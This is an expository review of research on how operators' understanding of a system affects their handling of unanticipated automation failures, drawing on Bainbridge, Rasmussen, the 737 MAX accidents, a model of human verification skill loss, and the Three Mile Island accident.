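# Operator Understanding and the Handling of Unanticipated Automation Failures

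## Operators, automation and unanticipated failures

Automation is the use of machines and computers to do work that people would otherwise do. In power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, it now does most of the routine control, while people set its targets, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, call these people operators.

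Designers foresee many failures, and operators have procedures and training for those. An unanticipated failure is one that nothing in the design, procedures or training prepared the operator for, so the operator has to work out on the spot what is happening and what to do. It seems obvious that operators who understand the system will handle such a failure better, but this is hard to test, partly because "understanding the system" and "handling a failure better" can each mean several things.

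### Supervisory control

This division of labor is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a US National Research Council workshop on the subject. In its definition, one or more people set the initial conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop. Closing a loop means repeatedly measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting to shrink the difference, with no person in between. The report's examples include power plants and modern aircraft.

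In a hypothetical chemical plant with a single vessel, a reaction gives off heat, and the liquid has to stay at 80 °C. A thermometer in the vessel sends its reading to an automatic controller. The controller opens a valve to let more cold water flow around the vessel when the reading is too high, and closes the valve a little when the reading is too low. The operator sits in a control room with a screen that shows the temperature and the valve's position, and a switch for taking manual control of the valve.

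In *Automation*, Sheridan divided a supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. In this plant the operator plans the batch and enters the target of 80 °C. After that, on most shifts, the operator only monitors, and very little happens on the screen.

Automated systems still have operators partly because nobody has managed to automate the rest of the job. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that even designers who want a plant without operators still need people for whatever work they have not figured out how to automate. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) likewise say that automated systems need pilots and other operators at least for conditions the designers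 failed to foresee. Operators are therefore needed largely for events that are, almost by definition, the hardest to prepare anyone for.

### How automation lets people down

The simplest way for automation to fail is for something to break, as when a valve jams, a thermometer's wire snaps or the power goes off. van Paassen and colleagues call this basic failure, and include in it wear, faulty maintenance and the loss of electrical or hydraulic supply. They write that most problems come from sensors and from the motors and other devices that carry out commands, and that outright calculation errors are rare. When a thermometer fails, the operator sees that the temperature control has stopped working, whether or not an engineer would count the thermometer as part of the controller.

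Automation can also do exactly what its designers intended, but in conditions they did not have in mind. Suppose the plant runs an unusual short batch with the vessel half empty. The thermometer now hangs in the air above the liquid, where it is only 60 °C. The controller takes this as the liquid's temperature and closes the cooling valve, so the reaction keeps getting hotter. Every part is working, but the designer had assumed a full vessel. van Paassen and colleagues call this design-induced failure and give a small real example from the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that lost a door plug, a panel in the side of its cabin, in flight. When cabin pressure failed, a device automatically opened the cockpit door, as its designers apparently intended, and the door slammed into a lavatory door and blocked it.

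Other failures give no signal, because automatic control can "camouflage" a fault, as Bainbridge pointed out, by working against its effects. In the plant, deposits might slowly build up in the cooling pipes. Suppose the valve is 40% open when the pipes are clean, and cooling rises in proportion to the opening. If *c* is the share of the original cooling power that remains, the controller must open the valve to 40% divided by *c* to remove the same heat. The valve is then 57% open when *c* is 0.7, 80% open at 0.5, and fully open at 0.4. Meanwhile, the temperature on the screen stays at 80 °C. It starts to climb only when the valve can open no further, and an operator who then switches to manual control has no cooling left to add. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously, and should also monitor the quantities they control for unusual movements.

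Real accidents often mix these. Two 737 MAX aircraft, flown by Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines, crashed after a faulty sensor fed false readings to a program called MCAS. The sensor measured the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift, and MCAS was meant to push the nose down before this happened. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the original version acted when the measured angle passed a threshold, the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. It then adjusted the aircraft's trim nose-down for 8.5 seconds, and repeated this for as long as those conditions held. A part broke, and software that worked as written made the problem much larger. Researchers dispute how far to stretch the term "automation failure". *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (Cooke) widens it to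 whole systems of people and machines, while *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the concept's limits as the boundaries of the system expand.

A failure's cause does not determine whether it was anticipated. A jammed valve is an anticipated failure if operators have rehearsed a checklist for it, however alarming it is. A failure can also be partly anticipated, as on the 737 MAX. Designers and test pilots expected crews to treat a fault in MCAS as a runaway trim, which had a written procedure. But that procedure covered only part of what crews faced. The sensor fault also set off many alarms and false instrument readings, and the pilots were already dealing with several apparent problems when MCAS began to act.

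Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, as Bainbridge noted, so a trainer can only present events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Every experiment on unanticipated failures has the same limit, because someone must think of the failure before it can surprise the participant.

### What there is to understand

In psychology, a mental model is a person's working picture of how a system behaves and why, used to explain and predict that behavior. In an automatically controlled plant, this picture has at least three things to cover: the process (here, the reaction and its heat), the automation (the controller and its rules), and the current state of both.

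A person can easily have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. A chemist may know that the reaction speeds up as it warms and will run away beyond some temperature, yet not know what the controller does with the valve when the thermometer's signal disappears. The programmer who wrote the controller knows that, but may know nothing about runaway reactions. An experienced operator who understands both but has just returned from two weeks' leave does not know that the valve has crept from 40% to 80% open in the meantime. A trainee can read every number on the screen correctly without being able to say what any of them implies. Bainbridge mentions the old practice of making operators keep a written log so that they pay attention, but notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

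Knowing the current state of a process takes more than looking at the screen. Bainbridge argued that a person in active control keeps in mind mainly the results of earlier predictions and decisions about the process, rather than the raw readings, and that this knowledge takes time to build up. She reported that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over quickly from an automatic controller does not have that time.

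The blocked cooling pipes show why all three can matter at once. The operator sees a temperature of 80 °C and a valve that is 80% open. An operator who understands the process can reason that the reaction is giving off no more heat than last month, so it should need no more cooling water. If the operator also understands the automation, they know that the controller will move the valve as far as necessary to hold 80 °C, so a steady temperature does not prove that nothing is wrong. Together with the valve's current position, this knowledge lets the operator conclude that the cooling is failing. Without any one of the three, the operator would see nothing abnormal on the screen.

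van Paassen and colleagues make a similar argument about MCAS. They imagine a person who watches the program's inputs during the two flights. The measured wing angle is far too high from the start, and yet the aircraft accelerates and climbs normally. Anyone who knows how aircraft fly, and what the program is for, would conclude that the sensor had failed. The real pilots could not have reasoned this way from that reading, because their instruments did not show it. The example is a thought experiment, worked out afterwards by people who knew the answer, and it demonstrates that understanding could have been enough to find the fault. Whether a crew with the reading in front of them would have found it in time, amid the alarms, is something only evidence about real people can settle.

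### Trust, reliance and understanding

People can easily confuse understanding a machine with trusting it. Lee and See's widely cited review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something acting on a person's behalf will help that person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behavior, which in the plant means leaving the switch on automatic.

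Trust influences whether operators rely on automation, but does not determine it. An operator responsible for four vessels may distrust a controller and still leave it on because there is no time to work the valve by hand. Another may trust it completely and still take over for an hour to keep in practice. Lee and See list workload and operators' confidence in their own ability among the other factors that affect reliance, so recording when operators switch the automation on or off does not, alone, measure their trust. The other much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention rather than an attitude: a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two in a simple model in which people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive.

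Neither trust nor reliance requires much understanding. Lee and See argue that trust matters most where automation is too complex for a complete understanding to be practical. An operator who has watched the controller hold 80 °C for ten years has good reason to trust it and may barely know how it works. But ten years of ordinary days with a full vessel are poor evidence about a half-empty one, whereas a person who knows where the thermometer is can at least reason about that case. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can really do. A good track record cannot calibrate trust for conditions that have never occurred.

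Three further terms describe what can happen to people who work with reliable machines. Complacency means not checking automation enough when it has usually been right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an aid's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it. An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of the system because the automation was doing the work. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) found in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* that some authors apply the phrase to any driver who has given up physical control, while others apply it only to drivers who have stopped monitoring the road. For handling failures, losing track of the system is more serious than giving up physical control.

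### Detection, diagnosis and recovery

Handling a failure involves noticing that something is wrong (detection), working out what it is (diagnosis), and bringing the process back to a safe state (recovery). Studies differ in which of these they measure, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Failures are harder to detect because monitoring is dull. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Systems therefore use alarms, but someone then has to notice when an alarm itself is broken. Understanding the system may help operators detect failures by giving them an idea of what the readings should be, but only if they are still watching the display.

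One would expect understanding to matter most in diagnosis. When a fault matches no checklist, the operator has to reason from how the system works rather than rely on practiced routine or stored if-then rules. The Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen called this knowledge-based behavior.

Recovery also draws on other abilities, and it does not always require a diagnosis first. If the operator can stop the reaction cheaply by flooding the vessel with cold water, the same response works for a jammed valve, a blocked pipe or a misplaced thermometer, and the operator can find the cause afterwards. An aircraft in flight cannot be stopped this way, so somebody has to keep it stable while somebody works out what is wrong. Bainbridge distinguished the manual skill needed to stabilize the process from the cognitive skill needed to find the fault, and she saw how the two interact. An operator whose manual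 skills have faded will make clumsy corrections, and then cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from the last correction. Some failures happen within seconds, too fast for any human response to help, and she thought only reliable automatic protection could handle them.

Merat and colleagues recount experiments by Wickens and Kessel from the 1970s and 1980s on pilots who had been left out of the control loop. These pilots were slower to detect changes in how the system responded to control, and recovered less well, than pilots who had kept controlling it by hand. The results show a benefit of being in active control, but they do not show whether the pilots who did better understood the system better or merely had fresher information about it.

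The question is whether operators who understand the process, the automation or the current state of both are better at detecting, diagnosing and recovering from failures nobody prepared them for. The evidence comes from theories of human control, accident investigations, surveys and incident reports, laboratory and simulator experiments, field studies of skill loss, and studies of people who check the work of AI systems. The studies of AI checking also bear on a problem Bainbridge raised in 1983, of how a person can check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than people do.

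## What theory predicts when automation fails

Much of the theory about taking over from automation goes back to *Ironies of Automation*. The argument has five steps, although Bainbridge did not number them herself:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify in advance. They leave operators to monitor the automation and to deal with abnormal conditions.
2. People are poor monitors of reliable machines, and they cannot check a computer's decisions as fast as it makes them.
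3. Manual skill fades without use.
4. The knowledge needed for diagnosis also fades without use, and an operator who is not controlling the process knows little about its current state.
5. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual just when they have less.

She concluded that automation leaves the operator with a task that only a person already in control of the process could do.

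Monitoring an automated system is difficult even for an attentive operator. A computer can process more variables than a person can, more quickly and by more exact criteria, so nobody can follow its rules alongside it in real time. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator's judgment is a poor standard for deciding which decisions to reject, which is why Bainbridge called the task impossible.

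Her evidence on manual skill came from studies of process operators who moved a plant from one steady level to another. Experienced operators took few actions and brought the output smoothly to the new level, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. Without practice, people lose skill, especially the finer judgment of how far to move a control and when, so an experienced operator can become an inexperienced one.

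She gave two reasons to expect the same of knowledge. People recall things more easily the more often they use them, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice would therefore leave operators with facts they half understand and soon forget. She also reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand. If so, some of the harm would appear only when those people retired.

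The argument applies best where automation rarely fails, since an operator who handles alarms all day gets plenty of practice. Bainbridge also did not think that automation always makes people perform worse. She cited Ephrath and Young, who found that manual control gave better results with a single control loop, but an autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots planned more in aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was flying, perhaps because it left them free to think.

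### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge wanted shutdown to be automatic where it is simple and cheap. Otherwise, operators might gain time with manual responses they have practiced until they can perform them without thinking. This works only if designers understand the possible failures well enough for the responses to cover every category of failure.

For monitoring, she recommended alarms, backed up by further alarms if necessary, and displays of the values the process should have. If operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. She advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

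To preserve skill, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some would have welcomed this. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present. The alternative is practice on simulators. A crude simulator can teach the basic behavior of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Learning to recognize known faults does not prepare operators for unknown ones, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies and give practice in solving problems with the information available. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

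Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend this criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, arguing that training and procedures often aim to make people perform uniformly, although systems work only because people vary what they do when events don't go as planned. Their example is the 737 MAX, whose pilots did not know that MCAS existed and so could not prepare for it. The argument is conceptual and does not specify how much freedom operators should have or which training would help them use it well.

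### Skills, rules and knowledge

Rasmussen's *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* came out in the same year as Bainbridge's paper. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017) links both to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators to eliminate human error. Rasmussen's three levels of behavior help explain why instructions are no longer enough when a fault is new.

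Rasmussen's example of an operator reading a flowmeter on a pipe with a valve can illustrate a single fault at all three levels. Suppose the pipe carries cooling water and has begun to leak between the meter and the valve. Ten liters a minute pass the meter, one escapes, and nine reach the valve.

Skill-based behavior is smooth, practiced action that needs no conscious attention. The operator adjusts the valve and keeps the needle perfectly at ten. At this level the needle is what Rasmussen called a signal, a quantity to track, and tracking it does not reveal the leak.

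Rule-based behavior follows a stored if-then rule, which may come from experience or a written procedure. The operator closes the valve, and the needle falls to one instead of zero. The reading is now a sign, meaning a cue for a familiar action. The operator's rule is to recalibrate the meter if it still shows a flow when the valve is closed, which is sensible in a plant where meters often drift.

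After recalibration, the needle still points to one, and the operator now has to think about what the number means. Water is passing the meter but cannot pass the closed valve, so it must be leaving the pipe somewhere in between. This is knowledge-based behavior. The reading has become a symbol, which represents a property of the system and can be used in reasoning.

An operator has to reason through an unanticipated failure because nobody has provided a rule for it. Signs can trigger an existing rule, but Rasmussen argued that they cannot help anyone make a new one or predict how a system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance. The operator instead has to set a goal, think of a plan and test it, either by trial and error on the real system or by reasoning with a mental model. Trial and error can be disastrous in a chemical plant, so a good mental model should be very valuable there. The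 operator does not need one when a general rule applies, such as shutting down whenever in doubt.

Such reasoning is hard because people can attend to only a few elements of a problem at once. Rasmussen wrote that they prefer sequences of simple steps and seldom go back to explore another possibility. He concluded from recordings of technicians and plant operators thinking aloud that they cope partly by changing the level at which they describe the system, from its pipes and valves up to its overall purpose. They use the purpose to work out what should be happening and the physical parts to explain why it is not.

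Operators must also notice that they need to reason. In the example, the operator first applied the wrong rule because the symptom looked familiar. Recalibrating by setting the needle to zero while the valve was closed would have erased the evidence of the leak. Rasmussen, Pedersen and colleagues (1981), in *Classification system for reporting events involving human malfunctions*, call this kind of error a "familiar association short-cut". The person realizes that the situation needs identifying, but familiar cues prompt the wrong task, and the person does not see that the case needs fresh analysis. One Three Mile Island operator told Congress that the crew were trying to work out which procedure to use when nobody had written one for what was happening.

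The 1981 classification also includes the opposite mistake, in which people reason laboriously about a situation that they could have explained with a familiar pattern, so knowledge-based behavior is not always better. Rasmussen based the model behind these categories on a preliminary analysis of 200 event reports. Such reports are evidence that people make these mistakes, but weak evidence of how often. Rasmussen and colleagues also warn that event reports generally lack reliable information about causes.

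### The same levels applied to machines

van Paassen and colleagues use Rasmussen's levels to describe the automation itself. An autopilot's continuous corrections correspond to skill, and the conditions that switch a function on or off correspond to stored rules. MCAS was a rule of this kind, and Boeing later made it stricter. In the updated version, the two wing-angle sensors must agree to within 5.5 degrees, and the program must not already have acted during the same event.

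Van Paassen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that conventional automation, such as autopilots and driver assistance, has nothing that corresponds to knowledge-based behavior. Either the designers did that thinking in advance, or the operator has to do it when the failure occurs. This gives a reason to expect operator understanding to matter, because no other part of the system can question whether a rule still makes sense. The argument may not hold for every later AI system.

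They divide automation failures into four classes:

- Basic failures, such as a broken sensor, resemble a person's failed attempt at a practiced action.
- Design-induced failures, such as the cockpit door that blocked a lavatory, resemble a person's use of the wrong rule.
- Coordination failures arise between the machine and its operator. For instance, a car's driver assistance may act on radar data that the driver cannot see, or brake suddenly for no reason the driver can find.
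- Systemic failures arise when several automatic functions interact with one another, the operators and the surroundings.

The 2009 crash of a Turkish Airlines flight near Amsterdam illustrates a systemic failure. The automatic throttle wrongly entered its mode for the flare, the last moments before touchdown, and reduced engine power. Meanwhile, the autopilot kept the aircraft on its vertical path, and the aircraft slowed until it stalled. The two MAX accidents also had systemic features. The same faulty sensor reading that set off MCAS also lowered the captain's displayed altitude by more than 200 feet and displayed airspeed by 13 knots, and triggered a stall warning that shook the control column.

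A real failure can belong to more than one class. On Qantas flight 72, an aircraft computer sent some data with the wrong label, which was a basic failure, and the software that was supposed to reject bad data let it through, which was a design flaw. Van Paassen and colleagues used the classification to think about known accidents, not to count how often each class occurs.

Theory suggests that different failures require different knowledge. Knowing how aircraft fly may be enough to suspect a broken sensor, but to explain a dozen simultaneous warnings, a pilot may also need to know which functions share that sensor. Van Paassen and colleagues acknowledge that pilots generally don't know how each function works internally, and compare decoding surprising indications to debugging software. Tighter integration can stop a single bad sensor from causing many alarms, but it makes the automation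 harder to understand. An operator's understanding of a complex aircraft will therefore always be incomplete, and more knowledge may help only if it happens to cover the functions involved.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

Bainbridge treated fading skill as a side effect of disuse, but an organization that foresees the loss could pay for more practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why it might let the skill fade anyway. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In their model, people and an automatic checker together look for a particular kind of error in a stream of work, and the checker sometimes stops working.

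The model needs a measure of how well people detect errors. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that they flag. A hit rate alone proves little, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, combines the two rates in an index called *d′* ("d prime"):

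*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its center, so z(0.5) is 0, and 5 percent of it lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the center, so z(0.05) is −1.645. Reviewers who flag half of the faulty items and half of the sound ones have a *d′* of 0, because they are only guessing.

In one of Gan and Gan's cases, reviewers without their checker catch 50.0 percent of errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work. Their *d′* is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. With the checker, they catch 91.1 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Since z(0.911) is about 1.348, their *d′* rises to 2.993.

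If the reviewers and the checker supply independent evidence, the square of their combined *d′* is the sum of the squares of their separate *d′* values. The reviewers alone have a *d′* of 1.645, which squares to 2.71. With the checker, *d′* is 2.993, which squares to 8.96, so the checker contributes the difference, 6.25. Of the reviewers' 2.71, people without special training would have 0.25, and the other 2.46 comes from skill that somebody has to maintain.

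Without a checker, an extra unit of skill raises these reviewers' detection from 50 to about 61 percent. With the checker, it raises detection only from 91.1 to about 93.5 percent, and with a better checker, which contributes 16 instead of 6.25, only from about 99.6 to 99.7 percent. The unit costs as much as before, but it now prevents hardly any errors on an ordinary day. An organization that weighs costs against benefits will therefore pay for less skill.

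Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. Each organization chooses how much routine work to keep as practice and how much separate training to provide, minimizing the cost of both plus the full expected harm from missed errors. The table shows what happens when the checker fails after working for a long time.

| Quality of checker | Practice kept | Skill held | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
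|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation whose settings are illustrative, not estimated from any real organization. As the checker improves, detection while it works rises from 86.8 to 99.3 percent, but detection when it first fails drops from 75.0 to 21.5 percent. The gap then narrows because the organizations start rebuilding skill immediately.

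Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, while the one with the worst checker misses 15.0 percent. The organization with the best checker does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3 percent against 23.0 percent. It has not been careless, and whether the trade-off is a bad one depends on how harmful errors are during a failure. An organization that must meet a minimum standard at all times would have to keep more skill than the cheapest policy provides.

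These numbers depend on several assumptions. Fifteen percent of skill is lost each period unless practice or training replaces it. The checker is down a fifth of the time in the long run, usually for several periods in a row, and contributes nothing during a failure. Errors are equally common whether or not it works, and everyone knows immediately when it has failed. The false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. If the organization with the best checker accepted a 20 percent rate during a failure, its initial detection rate would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 percent without any extra skill.

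The result also requires that skill and the checker be substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less valuable. Some tools make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving such a tool would be a reason to keep more skill. Finally, the organization must be free to cut practice. If a regulation kept skill at a fixed level, improving the checker would not change how people performed without it.

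Retraining people after a failure is not enough, because they must make the first decisions before the training takes effect. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, an organization needs one unit of skill throughout a failure, loses 10 percent of its skill each period, and must wait four periods for new training to help. Its existing skill has to cover the present decision and the next three, so it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 units.

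Even this model is optimistic for unanticipated failures. It defines skill as the ability to find one specified kind of error, and Gan and Gan write that it does not establish protection against unknown failure modes. It also omits automation bias and the operator's knowledge of the current situation. Gan and Gan suggest applying the model to people who check AI systems, but their calculations are not evidence that those people would lose skill.

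### Predictions that data could refute

If Bainbridge was right about monitoring, people should catch fewer of a machine's failures after it has worked reliably for a long time. An experiment can test this by varying the automation's reliability and comparing how many later failures people notice. The prediction would be wrong if people caught as many after using nearly perfect automation as after using a machine that often failed.

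Disuse should also lower skill, and later studies of pilots and clinicians have tried to measure this loss. If people's unaided performance stayed stable for years despite much less practice, that would be evidence against both Bainbridge and Gan and Gan. A simple comparison before and after automation is not enough to test this, because people's effort or the difficulty of their cases may change at the same time. Gan and Gan therefore propose introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and regularly testing the teams without it. Where natural errors are rare, researchers could plant known errors, called seeded errors, in otherwise verified work.

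Rasmussen's levels imply that system knowledge should help most with new faults. When a fault is familiar, an operator with the right rule needs little understanding, so people with and without system knowledge should do about equally well. Those with system knowledge should do better when no rule fits. An experiment testing this prediction has to include both kinds of fault, because an equal advantage on both would suggest that the training had a more general effect, such as making people more careful.

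If teaching trainees how the system works showed no benefit, the result would be harder to interpret. Trainees might follow a familiar but wrong rule and never begin to reason about the fault, or they might have learned the system only in a classroom, which Bainbridge expected to be of little use. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory easy to defend after a failed test. A fair test would give trainees practice in using their knowledge and check that they still had it when the fault appeared.

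Better displays should help diagnosis by leaving operators less to work out in their heads. *Coping with human errors through system design* (Rasmussen and Vicente) attributes many errors to interference between people's models, rules and habits, and concludes that displays should reduce this interference and help people recover from errors. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) built on such ideas in *Ecological interface design*, which presents a method for designing displays that support all three levels of behavior without forcing people to a higher level than the task requires. According to *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, they meant the method partly to help operators cope with events that designers had not anticipated, but later attempts to use it raised concerns about usability.

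In the chemical plant with the slowly blocking pipes, a display of this kind might plot the valve's opening against the heat that the cooling water removes. The operator would see that the water was removing only as much heat with the valve 80 percent open as it once did at 40 percent. The prediction would be wrong if operators with such a display diagnosed new faults no better than operators with ordinary readings.

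Bainbridge suspected that operators who take in a good display effortlessly might learn less about the process behind it, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. An experiment could test this by having people work with a good display for some weeks and then giving them a new fault with the display switched off.

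## The Three Mile Island investigations

Early on March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The automatic emergency equipment responded correctly, but the operators overrode it, and the reactor core suffered severe damage. The crew had plenty of time and most of the readings they needed, yet they misunderstood what was happening for more than two hours.

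President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It reported that October. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had licensed the operators, ordered another inquiry under a lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reviewed the investigations in *The Most Studied Nuclear Accident in History*, which describes them as differing in depth but generally consistent.

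### How the plant worked

Pumps push water around a closed circuit called the primary loop. The water picks up heat in the reactor core and transfers it in the steam generators to a separate supply of water, called feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives the turbine. The water in the primary loop is not supposed to boil, because steam cools the fuel less well, and fuel that is no longer under water can overheat. High pressure keeps the primary water liquid. Water boils at roughly 650°F at the plant's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi), compared with about 545°F at 1,000 psi.

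The pressurizer, a tank connected to the loop, maintains this pressure. It normally held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it. A relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high, and operators can close a second valve, the block valve, if the relief valve sticks open. If the loop loses water, emergency pumps can force in about 1,000 gallons a minute. Engineers call this high pressure injection.

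The operators used the water level in the pressurizer to judge whether the whole loop had enough water. This works when a water-filled pipe leaks, because pressure and level fall together. But a leak at the top of the pressurizer lets steam out. The pressure drops, the hot water elsewhere in the loop starts to boil, and the bubbles push water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 cubic feet of water have escaped and bubbles fill 150 cubic feet of the loop. The bubbles have pushed about 150 cubic feet of water into the pressurizer, and 100 of those have left through the valve. The pressurizer therefore holds 50 cubic feet more water than before, although the loop as a whole holds 100 less.

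### The first eight minutes

At 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., with the reactor at 97 percent power, the feedwater pumps stopped and the turbine shut down automatically. The water in the primary loop heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before.

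The relief valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. The operators concluded that it had shut because a light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding it open had gone off. The light indicated only the command sent to the valve and not the valve's position.

An operator also saw that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but did not notice two lights showing that valves were blocking their flow. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes, and the crew did not find the closed valves until the eighth minute. The Kemeny Commission concluded that this delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem to think about while more than 100 alarms went off.

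Two minutes into the accident, the pressure in the loop dropped sharply and high pressure injection started automatically. The operators saw the pressurizer level climbing and inferred that the loop had plenty of water. A few minutes later one of them, Edward Frederick, shut down one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Frederick told the Commission that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive." Between five and six minutes in, the water in the loop began to boil, which pushed the pressurizer level higher still. The operators responded by draining water from the loop.

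### The cues they discounted

Over the next two hours the crew received a good deal of other evidence of a leak, which the Commission pieced together afterwards.

| Time | What the operators saw | What they made of it | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early on | High temperature in the drain pipe below the relief valve | Heat left over from the valve's brief opening, in a pipe that usually ran hot | Steam and water were still escaping |
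| 4:11 | Alarm for water in the sump of the reactor's containment building | They did not know its source, and later stopped pumping it out in case it was radioactive | It came from the relief valve, through an overflowing drain tank |
| About 4:20 | High neutron count in the core; containment building getting hotter | They turned on coolers and fans, and did not recognize a leak | Steam bubbles had formed in the core, and steam was filling the building |
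| After 5:00 | The four main coolant pumps shaking violently | The pumps or pipes might break, so they stopped all four by 5:41 | The pumps were moving steam mixed with water |

The drain pipe is the hardest of these to reconcile with the view that better procedures would have been enough. One emergency procedure stated that 200°F in the pipe meant an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But one of the valves had been leaking slightly for some time, and the crew had learned to disregard high readings before the accident. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of about 200°F on ordinary days.

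George Kunder, the unit's superintendent for technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and noticed the central anomaly, a high pressurizer level together with low pressure, which he had never seen before. In Rasmussen's terms, the situation now called for knowledge-based reasoning, but noticing the anomaly was not enough to explain it.

The crew closed the block valve at 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened. It is unclear who suggested it. A representative of Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), the company that supplied the reactor system, asked about the valve in a telephone call shortly after 6:00. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the next shift proposed closing it, and another time that the crew could think of nothing else to try. If the second version is right, they stopped the leak without diagnosing it. They also did not act as if they knew how much water had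 been lost. Although much of the core was above the water, they did not restore full injection for almost another hour, and then ran it for only 18 minutes.

### How training led them there

The operators cut the injection because they saw the water level rising and had learned never to let the loop "go solid," or fill completely with water, including the pressurizer. Without a cushion of steam, the pressure is hard to control and the system might suffer damage.

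Mike Derivan was a shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar B&W reactor, and had the same kind of training. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he recalls that B&W stressed this rule so heavily that a candidate who controlled injection improperly would fail its certification exam. The rule suited leaks from the water-filled parts of the loop but was wrong for a leak from the steam at the top of the pressurizer, and the simulator training did not cover how a plant really behaves in that case. Derivan quotes an internal B&W memo from November 1977 in which an engineer, after consulting the training department, assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during any loss of coolant, which would mean that a rising level rules out a leak.

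Small leaks had also received too little study. The Kemeny Commission found that regulators and industry had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which happens too fast for people to help, so automatic equipment has to handle it. Smaller leaks develop slowly and leave more to the operators. A major government safety study had shown in 1974 that leaks of about this size were much more likely than large ones and could do as much harm. The neglect of small leaks resembles Bainbridge's complaint about designers who leave operators the tasks that the designers have not worked out themselves.

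The operators had a mental model of the process that led them to the right answer for most leaks, but it lacked the fact that the pressurizer level no longer shows how much water there is once the loop is boiling. The control room displayed the coolant's temperature and pressure, but the Commission noted that no instrument showed directly that the two together meant boiling. The operators would have had to work that out, and B&W's training had given them little reason to try.

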